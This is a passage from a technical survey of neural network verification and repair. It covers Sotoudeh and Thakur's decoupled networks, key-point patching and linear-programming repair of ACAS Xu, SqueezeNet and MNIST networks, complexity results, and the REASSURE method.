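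The start sets tend to be small. Over-approximations grow as they pass through the loop, and a small start set leaves more room for this growth. In the braking problem, the controlled car's initial speed varies only from 30 to 30.2. The pendulum check, however, started from a square that reached 70 percent of the way to the safety limits in each direction.

Another approach tries to prove safety at all times without following the state step by step. The cersyve problems in VNN-COMP each come with a safety certificate, a second network that marks a set of states. The verifier must show that every marked state meets the safety constraints and that one step from a marked state always leads to a marked state. The same argument applies when a reachable set falls back inside the start set, except that here the set comes from training. The verifier needs to consider only one step, but it must cover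 the entire state space, which has two to six dimensions in these problems.

### When a list of regions is the better choice

A branch-and-bound verifier is better for answering a single yes-or-no question about a network with many inputs. It can skip most of the regions, and it also works for networks with curved activation functions.

An exact list is better when the question is about a line or a plane and the answer has to be a complete set, such as a map of every advisory of an ACAS Xu network or all the states that a two-dimensional controller can reach. A verifier could check the slice part by part, but it would have to keep splitting the parts near a decision boundary. The list also helps when there are many questions about the same slice, since the translation happens once and each further question needs only simple geometry.

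The choice is less clear for yes-or-no questions about networks with only two inputs. The 2025 competition included several such problems, on networks with up to 67 million parameters. An exact method could in principle list the networks' regions over the whole input set. SyReNN did not take part in 2025 or 2026, so no competition results show how it would compare.

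## Patching the collision-avoidance network by changing a few weights

Once a verifier finds a fault in a network, retraining the network to correct it takes time, may require data that no longer exist, and can introduce new faults. In their 2019 paper on the representation, Sotoudeh and Thakur instead corrected an ACAS Xu network by changing a few weights to remove the suspicious advice that their maps had revealed.

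### The patching problem

The engineer first writes a specification, which is a finite list of pairs (X₁, Y₁), (X₂, Y₂) and so on. Each X is a convex polytope of inputs, and each Y is a convex set of outputs with flat sides. If θ stands for all the weights and biases, a patch is a change δ such that

f(x; θ + δ) lies in Yᵢ for every pair i and every input x in Xᵢ.

To remove the band of weak left turns, one pair in the specification would consist of a polygon X of intruder positions behind and to the left of the aircraft, and the set Y of outputs where "weak right" has the highest score. Other pairs would cover positions where the advice is already correct and require it to stay the same. Without them, a network that advised "weak right" everywhere would satisfy the specification.

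A patch can also correct faults that retraining would reproduce. The band may already be in the score table the network learned from, in which case a network retrained on that table would learn it again. A patch follows the engineer's specification instead, so its quality depends on the engineer's judgement.

### Why training and general solvers fall short

Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error on a finite list of examples. An engineer could sample positions from each polygon, label them with the right advice and train the network on them. Even if the error on these samples falls to zero, the network may still give wrong advice at positions between them.

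An exact map would show the remaining errors, and the engineer could add some of the positions where they occur to the samples and train again. Sotoudeh and Thakur rejected this loop as inefficient. It also might never end, because each round of training can create errors in new places.

The alternative is to give the whole specification to Z3, a solver like Reluplex but for logical and arithmetic conditions in general. In the Reluplex checks, the weights were known and the solver looked for one bad input. Here the unknowns are the weight changes, and the result has to be right for every input in the polygons. Sotoudeh and Thakur give three reasons why this is infeasible in practice:

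1. Changing a weight can switch neurons on or off. Suppose the first neuron of the small three-neuron network has the total wx − 1, where w was originally 1. At x = 0.8, the neuron outputs zero until w reaches 1.25, and 0.8w − 1 after that. With many neurons, the number of on-off combinations grows exponentially.
2. The requirement covers infinitely many inputs. A change δ in a first-layer weight adds δ·x to a neuron's total, and the solver must find one δ that works for every x in the polygon.
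3. Changes in different layers multiply each other. In y = w₂(w₁x + b₁) + b₂, the output contains the product w₂w₁. If both weights are unknown, the conditions are no longer linear, and more layers lead to products of more unknowns.

The method removes these obstacles by stopping weight changes from switching neurons on or off, replacing the infinitely many inputs with finitely many corners, and changing only one weight at a time.

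### Two copies of the weights

In an ordinary ReLU network, the same weights determine where the linear regions lie and which formula holds on each. A decoupled network keeps two copies of the weights, one to determine the regions and the other to determine the formulas. Sotoudeh and Thakur called it a masking network in 2019 and renamed it a decoupled network in 2021.

Every neuron in a decoupled network computes two totals, one with the activation copy of the weights and one with the value copy. Both copies receive the same input. The activation copy works exactly like an ordinary network. In the value copy, a neuron passes on its total if its counterpart in the activation copy is on, and outputs zero if the counterpart is off. If a and v are the two totals, the neuron's two outputs are

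(a, v) if a > 0, and (0, 0) otherwise.

The sign of v doesn't matter, so the value copy can pass on a negative number, which an ordinary ReLU never does. The network's final output comes only from the value copy.

At first the two copies are identical, so the decoupled network computes the same function as the original. A patch changes only the value copy. The activation copy takes no input from the value copy, so these changes cannot switch a neuron on or off.

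*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) illustrates the difference with the three-neuron network f(x) = ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). In the ordinary network, changing the first neuron's total from x − 1 to 2x − 1 moves its switching point from x = 1 to x = 0.5. In the decoupled network, the neuron still switches at x = 1 after the change, because the activation copy still uses x − 1.

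| Network | First region | Second region | Third region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1 to 0: x | 0 to 1: −x | 1 to 2: −1 |
| Ordinary, after the change | −1 to 0: x | 0 to 0.5: −x | 0.5 to 2: x − 1 |
| Decoupled, after the change | −1 to 0: x | 0 to 1: −x | 1 to 2: x − 1 |

At x = 0.8, for instance, the ordinary network's output changes from −0.8 to −0.2, while the decoupled network still gives −0.8.

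The decoupled network's output jumps at x = 1, where the formula for the left side gives −1 and the formula for the right side gives 0. An ordinary ReLU network is continuous because a neuron's output is zero when it switches. In a decoupled network, the value total can be nonzero when the activation total crosses zero. A decision boundary on a map of a patched network can therefore end abruptly at the border of a linear region.

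### From infinitely many inputs to the key points

Theorem 14 of the 2019 paper reduces the specification to a finite test. Let X be a polytope of inputs and Y a convex set of permitted outputs. When only the value copy changes, the patched network maps all of X into Y if and only if the new formula for each linear region of the original network on X maps every corner of that region into Y.

The proof uses the corner rule. Inside a linear region, the activation copy keeps the same neurons on, so the value copy computes a single affine function there, whatever its weights. It is therefore enough to check the corners.

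The corners are called key points. If a polygon in the specification covers only part of a linear region, the key points are the corners of the overlap. The program can compute all the key points before it searches for a patch, because changing the value copy doesn't move them.

A key point on the border between two regions needs a separate check for each region, because the output may jump there. In the 2021 paper, Sotoudeh and Thakur consider a requirement on the three-neuron network for all inputs from 0.5 to 1.5. They list the key points as 0.5, 1, 1 and 1.5, repeating 1 to check the formulas to its left and right.

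The two 2019 accounts of the method each contain a slip on this point. In the longer paper, the formula for the full list of conditions joins the corners of a region with "or", so one good corner would be enough. The theorem requires "and". *Correcting Deep Neural Networks with Small, Generalizing Patches*, a workshop paper by Sotoudeh and Thakur, uses "and" in the corresponding formula, but its theorem tests the network's own output at each corner instead of each region's formula. At a jump, the network has only one output, so this test could miss a violation on the other side.

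### One neuron at the point (3, 0.5)

Sotoudeh and Thakur demonstrate the remaining step on an invented network with two inputs, three neurons and two outputs:

h₁ = ReLU(−x₁ + x₂ − 0.5), h₂ = ReLU(x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₂)

y₁ = h₁ + h₂ + h₃, y₂ = 1 − h₂ − h₃

At one of the key points, (3, 0.5), the totals are −3, 3 and 0.5, so the first neuron is off and the other two are on. The outputs are y₁ = 3.5 and y₂ = −2.5.

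Now change the second neuron in the value copy. Its weights on x₁ and x₂ go from 1 and 0 to 1 + a and b, and its bias goes from 0 to c. At (3, 0.5) its value total becomes 3(1 + a) + 0.5b + c. The activation copy still has this neuron on, so the total passes through unchanged, and the outputs are

y₁ = 3.5 + 3a + 0.5b + c

y₂ = −2.5 − 3a − 0.5b − c.

Both formulas are affine in a, b and c. In the ordinary network, they would hold only while the neuron's total stayed positive, and a large enough reduction would switch the neuron off.

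The specification requires y₁ ≥ y₂ at this point, which simplifies to 3a + 0.5b + c ≥ −3. Every other key point gives similar linear conditions, so the infinite specification reduces to a finite list of inequalities in a few unknowns.

The workshop paper states the general rule that changing a single weight by δ in the value copy changes each output by exactly δ times that output's derivative with respect to the weight. For an ordinary network, this is only an approximation for small changes. In 2021, Sotoudeh and Thakur extended the rule to all the weights of one layer at once, which made repair by linear programming possible.

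### Searching one weight at a time

In 2019 Sotoudeh and Thakur considered solving for several weights in a layer together, but the specifications often produced well over 30,000 key points, and the Z3 solver was very slow with several weights free to change. They therefore allowed only one weight to change in each step.

With one unknown, each key point gives an interval of acceptable changes. Suppose advisory k should win at a key point. Let yₖ be its current score and gₖ the score's derivative with respect to the weight, and let yⱼ and gⱼ be the same quantities for a rival advisory j. After a change δ, advisory k is still at least level with j if

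(yₖ − yⱼ) + δ(gₖ − gⱼ) ≥ 0.

This sets a lower or an upper limit on δ, unless the two derivatives are equal, in which case changing the weight doesn't affect the comparison. Each ACAS Xu advisory is compared with four others, and the values of δ that satisfy all four comparisons form an interval, which may be unbounded or empty.

This example illustrates the search using the earlier small network and four invented requirements. The last three columns give the acceptable changes to each parameter of the second neuron if its other two parameters stay the same.

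| Key point | Larger output should be | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0.5) | y₁ | at least −1 | at least −6 | at least −3 |
| (0.5, 0.2) | y₂ | at most −0.4 | at most −1 | at most −0.2 |
| (1, 0.4) | y₂ | at most −0.9 | at most −2.25 | at most −0.9 |
| (1, 0.2) | y₁ | at least −0.7 | at least −3.5 | at least −0.7 |

The unpatched network meets two of the four requirements, those for (3, 0.5) and (1, 0.2). Changing a alone or c alone can meet at most three, because the last two rows have incompatible conditions in those columns. But changing b alone to any value from −3.5 to −2.25 meets all four.

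The program finds such a range by sorting the ends of all the intervals and sweeping through them from left to right, counting how many requirements are met. For b, the count starts at two, rises to three at −6 and to four at −3.5, then drops to three just after −2.25 and to two just after −1. The best range is therefore from −3.5 to −2.25, and the program picks the value in it closest to zero, −2.25. For n requirements, this takes on the order of n log n steps.

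After doing this for every weight in a layer, the program makes the single change that satisfies the most requirements, then starts again from the patched network. This search is greedy because each step takes the largest immediate gain. The number of requirements met never falls, and the search must end because that number cannot exceed the total.

The greedy search may still miss the best possible patch, because it would not find two changes that help only when made together. It also treats all requirements equally, so it will break one that the network already meets if this satisfies two others. The pairs included to protect good advice therefore don't guarantee that the patch will preserve it.

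Choosing the smallest change also leaves the point (1, 0.4) on the decision boundary. With b = −2.25, both outputs there are exactly 0.5, so a tiny rounding error could produce the wrong decision. Requiring a small margin in favor of the correct output would avoid this problem.

### Three patches

Sotoudeh and Thakur wrote three specifications for one slice of an ACAS Xu network. "Pockets" was meant to remove the pockets of strong turns, and "Bands" was meant to remove the band of weak left turns. "Symmetry" was meant to move the off-centre border between strong left and strong right turns so that the two sides of the map would match.

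For each specification, they ran five steps of the search, each changing one of the network's roughly 13,000 weights and biases. They then checked the same kind of requirements on the second slice they had mapped, where both aircraft fly faster. The search had not used this slice. The table gives the percentage of requirements met before and after the five changes.

| Patch | Patched slice, before | Patched slice, after | Faster slice, before | Faster slice, after | Mean seconds per step |
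|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pockets | 99.6 | 99.994 | 99.3 | 99.7 | 23.6 |
| Bands | 99.6 | 99.98 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 15.9 |
| Symmetry | 88.5 | 97.0 | 88.9 | 95.6 | 4.7 |

A whole patch took between about 25 seconds and two minutes on 16 processor cores. The pockets and the band were gone from the new maps of the patched slice. In the Pockets experiment, the first weight change alone removed the out-of-place area of "strong left" on the faster slice.

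The network already met most of the requirements before patching, so the share of unmet requirements is more informative than the share met. On the patched slice, the unmet share fell from 0.4 to 0.006 percent for Pockets, from 0.4 to 0.02 percent for Bands, and from 11.5 to 3 percent for Symmetry. About a quarter of the Symmetry violations remained. This specification involved moving a long border rather than removing small areas, and changing five weights may not be enough to do that.

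The patches worked less well on the faster slice. The share of unmet requirements fell from 0.7 to 0.3 percent for Pockets and from 11.1 to 4.4 percent for Symmetry, leaving about 40 percent of the violations in each case. For Bands, it fell only from 0.3 to 0.2 percent, and because the figures are rounded to one decimal place, the true improvement could be close to zero.

Running a decoupled network could take twice as much computation as the original, since it has two copies of the weights. But when the copies differ in only a few places, a program can compute the shared part once and keep track of the differences. Two of the three patches changed the last layer of weights before the final ReLU layer, so they add at most one multiplication and one addition per changed weight.

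The remaining patch changed only the output layer and added no computation. No ReLU follows that layer, so the two copies of the network have the same ReLUs active for every input. The patched network is therefore an ordinary ReLU network with a few new output weights, and its scores change continuously with the input.

### The new fault

The Symmetry patch also introduced a fault. On the faster slice, the patched network advised "strong right" in a small area where the original had advised "weak left". Unlike the original pockets, this one reverses the direction of the turn. The share of requirements met on that slice still rose from 88.9 to 95.6 percent.

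A decoupled network keeps the linear regions fixed, but a weight change can still affect inputs outside the specification. Changing the weight between two neurons can alter the scores anywhere in the five-dimensional input space where both neurons are on, while the specification covers only polygons on a single two-dimensional slice. The search had no information about the faster slice, so nothing stopped it from making the advice there worse.

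Even on the patched slice, a 99.994 percent pass rate does not guarantee correct advice, because Theorem 14 covers a polygon only if every key point passes. With 30,000 key points, 0.006 percent would be about two failures. Each key point is a corner of a region, and a failing corner means that the region has some wrong advice around it. The percentage does not show how large or dangerous that area is. A large region may have only three or four corners, while hundreds of corners may lie close together where the regions are tiny.

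The percentage also counts all faults equally. Advice to turn strongly instead of weakly counts as one failure, and so does advice to turn towards the intruder. An engineer who cares more about the second kind could weight those requirements more heavily, which the sweep could handle just as easily. A better safeguard would be to reject any patch that misses a requirement, as the 2021 method does but the greedy search does not.

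### Do small patches generalize?

A patch based on one slice could overfit, correcting the listed polygons but not the same fault elsewhere. In the workshop paper, Sotoudeh and Thakur hoped to avoid this by changing only a few weights, each by a small amount. If this worked, an engineer could correct a fault on a flat map, which people can read, and expect the correction to carry over to the other three dimensions.

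Earlier patching methods by Kauschke and co-authors instead leave the original network in place and add two models: a decision tree that predicts when the network needs correcting, and a second model that takes over from part or all of the network in those cases. Those methods also learn from a finite list of examples, whereas a specification for ACAS Xu can cover whole areas of the map.

The workshop paper reports the same three patches and percentages as the longer one, so it adds no independent evidence. The results show that five weight changes can carry over to a second slice. Sotoudeh and Thakur did not compare their patches with larger ones that meet the same requirements, so it is unclear whether the patches carry over because they are small. The second slice is also close to the first, with the same relative heading and only slightly higher speeds, so a slice with a different heading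 would have been a harder test.

An engineer can include polygons from several slices in one specification, so the search could have covered the faster slice too. This would probably have exposed the new fault, but the gaps between slices would still not have been covered.

Neither 2019 paper reports how a patched network performs in flight simulations. Repeating the simulated encounters of Julian and colleagues with a patched network would show whether removing the band prevents near-collisions or causes new ones. The maps and percentages cover only single decisions, but the effect of a patch depends on whole sequences of them, because a weak left turn that looks wrong on the map lasts only until the network next updates its advice.

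## Repair by linear programming, with a guarantee

The greedy search changes one weight at a time and can leave some requirements unmet. In 2021 Sotoudeh and Thakur replaced it with a method that solves for all the weights of one layer at once. The method either finds the smallest change to the layer that meets every requirement, or proves that no change to the layer's value weights can meet them all.

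### Why one layer gives a linear problem

Take a decoupled network, fix an input x, and change only the value weights of one layer. The layers before it still pass on the same numbers. Each neuron in the layer multiplies these numbers by its weights and adds up the products, so its total is an affine function of the weights. The activation copy, which has not changed, determines whether the neuron passes this total on. The later layers then multiply the results by fixed weights of their own. The final output is therefore an affine function of all the layer's weights together:

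N(x; Δ) = N(x) + J(x) · Δ

Here Δ is the list of weight changes, and J(x) contains the derivative of each output with respect to each weight. Like the single-weight rule of 2019, this formula is exact for changes of any size. It would fail if two layers changed, because the output would then contain products of unknown changes.

Every requirement on the output at x becomes one or more linear inequalities in Δ. With nine classes, for example, each image contributes eight inequalities, because the correct class must score higher than each of the eight wrong ones. Solving a linear program means finding numbers that satisfy a list of such inequalities and minimize some linear quantity. Known algorithms do this in polynomial time. Sotoudeh and Thakur used the commercial solver Gurobi.

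The linear program minimizes the size of the repair, measured as either the sum of the absolute values of the changes or the largest absolute value among them. The absolute value of a change p is not linear, but the program can include an extra unknown u with the constraints u ≥ p and u ≥ −p, and minimize u instead.

The method also works for smooth activation functions if the specification is a finite list of points. A tanh neuron has no on or off state, so the decoupled network replaces its curve with the tangent at the activation copy's total. If that total is −1, the value copy turns its own total v into about −0.76 + 0.42(v + 1). The output therefore remains affine in the value weights. With smooth activations, the method cannot repair whole polytopes, because the tangent changes from one input to the next and the network has no regions on which it is affine.

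### A repair at two points

Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate the method on the three-neuron network f(x) = ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which outputs −0.5 at x = 0.5 and −1 at x = 1.5. Suppose the output must lie between −1 and −0.8 at the first point and between −0.2 and 0 at the second.

The repair may change the first layer. Let the total of the neuron x become (1 + p)x, and let the total of the neuron x − 1 become (1 + q)x − 1 + r. The neuron −x is off at both points, so changing its weight would achieve nothing. At 0.5 only the neuron x is on, and at 1.5 the neuron x − 1 is on as well, so the outputs are

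−0.5 − 0.5p  and  −1 − 1.5p + 1.5q + r.

The requirements simplify to

0.6 ≤ p ≤ 1  and  0.8 ≤ −1.5p + 1.5q + r ≤ 1.

To minimize the sum of the changes, p should be as small as possible, since a larger p would also force q or r up. With p = 0.6, the second condition requires 1.5q + r to be at least 1.7. A unit of q adds 1.5 and a unit of r only 1, so the smallest sum uses q alone, with q = 1.7/1.5 ≈ 1.13 and r = 0. The outputs are then −0.5 − 0.3 = −0.8 and −1 − 0.9 + 1.7 = −0.2, as required.

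Minimizing the largest single change gives a different repair, p = 0.6 and q = r = 0.68, with the same outputs at the two points.

As in the greedy search, choosing the smallest change leaves both outputs exactly at the limit the specification allows. Rounding q to 1.13 changes the output at 1.5 to −0.205, which violates the requirement.

The repair has side effects between the two points. The formula in the second region is now −1.6x instead of −x, so the output at x = 0.9 falls from −0.9 to −1.44, although the original network never went below −1 on this interval. At x = 1 the output jumps from −1.6 to about −0.47. The guarantee still holds because the specification covered only two inputs.

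### A repair on an interval

The engineer can control the inputs in between by specifying a whole interval. Suppose the output must lie between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. The key points are 0.5 and 1 for the second region, and 1 and 1.5 for the third.

| Key point | Region | Output after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | second | −0.5 − 0.5p |
| 1 | second | −1 − p |
| 1 | third | −1 − p + q + r |
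| 1.5 | third | −1 − 1.5p + 1.5q + r |

(The paper's list omits q + r in the third row, but this does not affect the solution.) The first row requires p ≥ −0.2 and the second requires p ≤ −0.2, so p = −0.2. With q = r = 0, the four outputs are −0.4, −0.8, −0.8 and −0.7, all permitted. The smallest repair is therefore the single change p = −0.2, which guarantees that the network meets the requirement for infinitely many inputs.

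A slightly stricter specification has no solution. If the output must stay between −0.75 and −0.4, the first row still requires p ≥ −0.2, but the second now requires p ≤ −0.25. For a large network, the solver detects such contradictions among thousands of inequalities. When gradient descent fails, the engineer can't tell whether the task is impossible or the learning rate was wrong.

The impossibility proof applies only to the chosen layer of the decoupled network. Changing the same layer of an ordinary network can satisfy the stricter specification, because it can move a switching point. With p = −0.2, q = 0 and r = 0.2, the neuron x − 1 becomes x − 0.8 and switches on at 0.8 instead of 1. The output is then −0.8x up to that point and 0.2x − 0.8 after it, so it stays between −0.64 and −0.4 on the whole interval.

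### SqueezeNet and the choice of layer

Sotoudeh and Thakur compared their method with fine-tuning, which continues gradient descent on the repair examples until the network gets all of them right. They also tried a version that trains only one layer, penalizes large changes, and stops when accuracy on a held-out quarter of the examples begins to fall. They measured, in percentage points, the accuracy lost on data the network handled before (drawdown) and the accuracy gained on similar faulty inputs outside the specification (generalization). All methods ran on 32 processor cores without a graphics processor.

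The first experiment used SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 18 layers and 727,626 parameters, restricted to nine classes. It classified 93.6 percent of ordinary validation images correctly, but only 18.6 percent of "natural adversarial examples", which are unaltered photographs that networks tend to misclassify. It classified one of these, a photograph of a fox squirrel, as a sea lion with 99 percent confidence. The specification required the correct class for 100, 200, 400 or all 752 of these images.

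Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired each of ten layers separately and reported the layer with the lowest drawdown as the main result. The appendix also gives the worst layer. Fine-tuning changed all layers at once, and the table shows the range over two settings.

| Images | Drawdown, best layer | Drawdown, worst layer | Drawdown, fine-tuning | Minutes, best layer | Minutes, all layers in turn | Minutes, fine-tuning |
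|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 | 39.0 | 8.2–10.2 | 1.7 | 15 | 5–9 |
| 200 | 1.1 | 40.8 | 9.6 | 2.8 | 31 | 12–27 |
| 400 | 5.1 | 51.4 | 11.1–13.8 | 4.8 | 67 | 34–69 |
| 752 | 5.3 | 58.8 | 13.4–15.4 | 8.5 | 250 | 82–153 |

With a good choice of layer, the repair lost at most about half as much accuracy as fine-tuning, but with the worst choice it lost several times as much. Finding the best layer requires trying several, so it is fairer to compare the total time for all layers with fine-tuning, and by that measure fine-tuning was no slower. Repairing the layers in parallel would reduce the total from 250 minutes to 86. The table leaves out the trial and error needed to find good settings for fine-tuning.

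The drawdown figures for the best layer are also slightly optimistic. Sotoudeh and Thakur picked the layer using the same 500 or so validation images they report the result on, so some of its advantage may be luck. Choosing the layer with a separate set of images would have avoided this. However, the later layers consistently did better than the early ones, so an engineer could start with the later layers and skip most of the search.

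For all 752 images, the method found repairs in seven of the ten layers, proved that two layers had none, and ran out of time on the remaining one. The gentler version of fine-tuning lost no accuracy but repaired almost nothing, never getting more than 28 percent of the specified images right. This experiment did not measure generalization, because the images share no fault that a repair could also correct in other images.

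### Digits in fog

The second experiment specified whole lines of inputs. A three-layer MNIST network classified 96.5 percent of clean test digits correctly, but only 19.5 percent of digits covered in artificial fog. Each line ran from a clean digit to its foggy version, and the network had to give the right answer at every level of fog in between. With 100 lines there were 16,024 key points, two for each region on a line, so an average line crossed about 80 regions.

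Fine-tuning can't train on a whole line, so Sotoudeh and Thakur used random points from the lines, as many as there were key points. They ran it at two learning rates. Each table cell gives drawdown first and generalization second.

| Lines | Repair of layer 2 | Repair of layer 3 | Fine-tuning, rate 0.05 | Fine-tuning, rate 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3, 30.7 | 5.7, 32.1 | 56.0, 4.2 | 8.3, 27.5 |
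| 25 | 1.8, 35.5 | 5.5, 38.3 | 36.5, 22.4 | 3.8, 51.0 |
| 50 | 2.6, 38.3 | 5.9, 44.5 | 85.2, −8.2 | 4.7, 55.8 |
| 100 | 2.4, 42.9 | 5.9, 46.0 | 31.4, 37.7 | 3.2, 60.0 |

Fine-tuning did badly at the higher learning rate. With 50 lines, it got stuck and left a network that did little better than guessing. The repair needs no learning rate, so it can't fail this way. It also did better than both versions of fine-tuning when there were only ten lines to learn from.

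At the lower rate, however, fine-tuning with 25 or more lines was the better method for most practical purposes. It beat the repair of layer 3 on both measures. Compared with the repair of layer 2, it was 0.8 to 2.1 points less accurate on clean digits but 15 to 18 points more accurate on foggy ones. Sotoudeh and Thakur write that fine-tuning sometimes generalizes slightly better at the cost of higher drawdown, which understates these results. Fine-tuning was also faster, taking 1.6 seconds with 100 lines, compared with 18 seconds for layer 3 and 11 minutes for layer 2, which has about ten times as many weights to solve for.

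The repair's remaining advantage is its guarantee. The fine-tuned networks were correct at the sampled points but may have made errors between them, and Sotoudeh and Thakur do not report checking these networks exactly over the whole lines. That check would have taken about a second, judging by how long their program took to find the linear regions.

More recent work also suggests that fine-tuning can be a strong competitor. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026), it repaired all 18 small networks in every run, taking about three seconds each time. Those networks are far smaller than SqueezeNet, and the repairs are not guaranteed to hold on untested inputs, but the result shows that fine-tuning need not fail as it did in 2021.

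### ACAS Xu again

In the third experiment, Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired an ACAS Xu network that Katz and colleagues had shown to violate a safety property. This property permits only two of the five advisories for a certain five-dimensional set of encounters. The exact method can't list the regions in five dimensions, so the specification covered ten randomly chosen two-dimensional slices that contained violations.

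The outputs for which either of two advisories wins do not form a convex set, so the corner rule does not apply to them directly. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore required each key point to get whichever of the two permitted advisories scored higher in the original network. This is enough only if all corners of a region get the same advisory. A region where the two scores cross would first have to be cut along the line where they are equal, and the paper does not mention such a cut. Without it, the guarantee would have gaps in those regions.

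The solver proved that no layer except the last could be repaired. Repairing the last layer took 21.2 seconds, including 1.5 seconds to find the linear regions, 1.8 to compute the derivatives, and 7 to solve the linear program. There were more than 150,000 key points, but only 255 weights and biases to solve for.

The repaired network was tested on 5,466 violations from 12 other random slices and on the same number of inputs that the original network had handled correctly. It got 5,176 of the violations right and made no errors on the other inputs. Sotoudeh and colleagues later summarized this as 95 percent generalization and zero drawdown.

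Fine-tuning ran for 78 minutes before Sotoudeh and Thakur stopped it. It corrected slightly more of the violations (96 percent) but made the network wrong on 650 of the 5,466 inputs it had previously gotten right, or 12 percent. Even on its own training sample, errors rose from 3 to 181.

The comparison also put fine-tuning at a disadvantage. Its sample contained as many random points as there were key points, so those three errors were its only examples of the fault among more than 150,000 inputs. An engineer could have sampled more heavily where the exact regions had already shown violations. The gentler version of fine-tuning did much better on the test inputs, despite having equally few examples of the fault. Applied to either of the last two layers, it corrected all 5,466 violations in under three seconds, with a drawdown below 1 percent. On the training sample, however, it too raised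 the number of errors, to between 10 and 50 depending on the layer.

### What the guarantee covers

The repaired ACAS Xu network still violates the safety property on 290 test inputs. This is consistent with the guarantee, which covers only the ten slices in the specification. The zero drawdown was measured on 5,466 test inputs and is not guaranteed. Even if those inputs were independent random draws, zero errors would be compatible with a true error rate of about one in 1,800, and inputs from a few slices are not independent. An engineer who needs certainty that the repair preserves existing good advice has to include that advice in the specification, which adds key points and may make the linear program unsolvable.

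"Smallest" also has a narrow meaning. The repair is the smallest possible change to the weights of one layer, but a repair that changes several layers can be smaller. Suppose the slope in the second region of the three-neuron network has to go from −1 to −1.6. A change to the first layer alone must add 0.6 to a weight. But the slope is the product of a weight in each layer, so increasing the size of both weights by about 0.265 has the same effect, for a total of 0.53. Refaeli and Katz (2021) presented a tool for multi-layer repairs in *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks*. Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest repairing several layers in turn, or solving for all of them at once with quadratic conditions instead of linear ones.

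Even a small change in weights can cause a large change in behaviour. All ten SqueezeNet repairs were the smallest possible for their layers, yet with 200 images their drawdown ranged from 1.1 to 40.8 points. The size of a weight change also depends on arbitrary scaling. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's function unchanged but changes which repair is smallest.

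A repair to any layer before the last ReLU generally leaves a decoupled network, which software for ordinary networks may not accept. Sotoudeh and Thakur left the conversion back to an ordinary network for future work. The ACAS Xu repair avoids this problem because it changed only the output layer, as one of the 2019 patches did. Sotoudeh and Thakur note that repairing an output layer is a linear program even without decoupling, so the success on ACAS Xu is evidence for the use of key points but not for decoupling. The SqueezeNet and fog experiments do test decoupling.

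### Why repairing an ordinary network is harder

Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (2020), in *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification*, used a verifier to look for the smallest change that would repair an ordinary network. According to Sotoudeh and Thakur, that method could repair only three points of an ACAS Xu network after running for a few days. They also note that repairing a single layer of an ordinary network is NP-hard.

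In September 2026, Wurm examined a more general version of the problem. The task is to decide whether a single patch that changes at most k weights, within given limits, can make the network meet a requirement for every input in a polytope. Checking one finished network is already hard, and repair adds a search over patches.

Wurm proves two upper bounds on how hard repair can be. If the new weights must come from a finite grid, the problem belongs to the class Σ₂ᵖ, which contains questions of the form "is there a choice that succeeds against every reply?" where a computer can quickly check any given choice and reply. If the weights can be any real numbers, the problem belongs to ∃∀ℝ, a similar class for polynomial conditions on real numbers. Wurm conjectures that repair is as hard as the hardest problems in each class. Repair is at least as hard as verification, because with k = 0 the question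 is whether the unchanged network meets the requirement.

Like the 2019 search, the 2021 method avoids the difficulty by using key points, decoupling the network and restricting what may change, but it changes one layer instead of one weight. For an ordinary network, repair is NP-hard even if the specification is a finite list of points and only one hidden layer may change, solely because neurons can still switch on or off. Decoupling makes this case easy because the method then searches a different set of networks. It therefore solves a different problem from Wurm's and does not contradict his results.

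The difficulty of the problem also depends on how the size of a change is measured. Wurm limits the number of changed weights, while the linear program minimizes the sum of the changes or the largest change. Finding a solution with the fewest nonzero entries is NP-hard even for ordinary linear equations, so a limit like Wurm's would make the decoupled problem hard again.

Wurm also warns that repair tools change the problem they are solving when they search over real numbers and then round the result. In a network that stores its weights at low precision, rounding can undo the guarantee, as in the two-point example, unless the requirements include a small margin.

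For polytopes, the method's running time is polynomial in the number of key points, which can be enormous. No method could avoid this difficulty altogether. A network meets its specification exactly when its smallest repair is no change, so any program that finds smallest repairs can also verify networks. Sälzer and Lange (2021) proved that deciding whether a network can produce a given kind of output is NP-hard even with one layer. The method could handle the 150,000 key points on two-dimensional slices of ACAS Xu, but it cannot repair the network's violation of the full five-dimensional safety property.

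## Later repair methods: keeping the architecture and avoiding the list of regions

The linear program that Sotoudeh and Thakur published in 2021 guarantees the outputs it repairs, but the weight changes can alter outputs far from the fault, and most repairs leave a network with two copies of its weights. Repairing a whole area also requires a list of its linear regions, which in practice limits the method to lines and planes. Later methods each remove at least one of these limitations.

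### A patch confined to one region

*Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Fu and Li, 2021) proposed a method called REASSURE, which leaves all the existing weights unchanged. For a faulty input, it builds a small patch network and adds that network's output to the output of the original.

1. Run the network on the input and record which neurons are on. Each neuron's state gives a linear inequality, and together these inequalities describe the linear region that contains the input.
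2. Find an affine correction p that makes the output acceptable everywhere in that region. Among all such corrections, choose one whose largest value in the region is as small as possible.
3. Build a support function g from ReLU neurons. It equals 1 in the region and falls to 0 within a short distance outside it.
4. Combine the two into the patch

h(x) = ReLU(p(x) − K(1 − g(x))) − ReLU(−p(x) − K(1 − g(x))),

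where K is at least as large as p ever gets, in either direction. In the region, g is 1 and the patch equals p. Where g is 0, both ReLUs output zero and the network behaves as before.

The three-neuron network f(x) = ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals −x between 0 and 1. If its output must not drop below −0.8 there, the correction p(x) = 0.2x is enough. With K = 0.4 and a support function that falls to zero over a distance of 0.1, the patch vanishes by x = 1.053, and beyond that point the output is −1, as before. The weight change used earlier for the same requirement also altered the output everywhere between x = 1 and x = 2. The patched network is still an ordinary, continuous ReLU network, whereas a decoupled network can be discontinuous.

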